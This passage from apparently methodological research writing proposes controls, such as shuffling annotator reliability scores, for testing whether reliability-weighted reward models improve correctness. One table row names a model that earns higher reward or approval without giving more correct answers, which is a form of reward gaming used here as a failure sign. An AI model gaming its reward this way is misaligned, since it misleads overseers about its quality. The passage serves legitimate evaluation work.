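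The most important control is to shuffle the reliability scores among the labels, so that the values stay the same but no longer match the labels they describe. Suppose half the annotators in the running example can't check correctness, and their labels get β = 0 on conflicting pairs. The correct scores then raise the weight on correctness from 0.9 to 2, while shuffled scores return it to about 0.9 because the labels that still count are a random sample. If a method keeps its gain after shuffling, the gain must come from something other than the match between scores and labels, such as a smaller effective dataset. Shuffling can also change the scale of all the rewards, so the developer should compare the ratio of the weights.

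A second test would shuffle the scores within each subject to separate expertise from difficulty. If the gain remains, the scores mainly show which subjects are hard, and if it disappears, they show which labels to trust within a subject.

Finally, the developer would train a language model on each reward, using several random seeds, and check the models' answers against verified facts. The table lists the results that would count for or against the method.

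| Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Gold accuracy at similar length | Rises | Stays the same, with gains only where the wrong answer is longer |
| Correctness relative to length | Moves towards the informed annotators' ratio | Stays the same or goes well past it |
| Scores shuffled across all labels | Gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Pairs that everyone can judge | Agreement with annotators holds | Agreement falls |
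| Trained language model | More correct answers at similar length | Higher reward or approval, but no more correct answers |

Lower agreement with the original labels on the conflicting pairs would not be evidence for or against the method, because many of those labels are wrong under the true reward.
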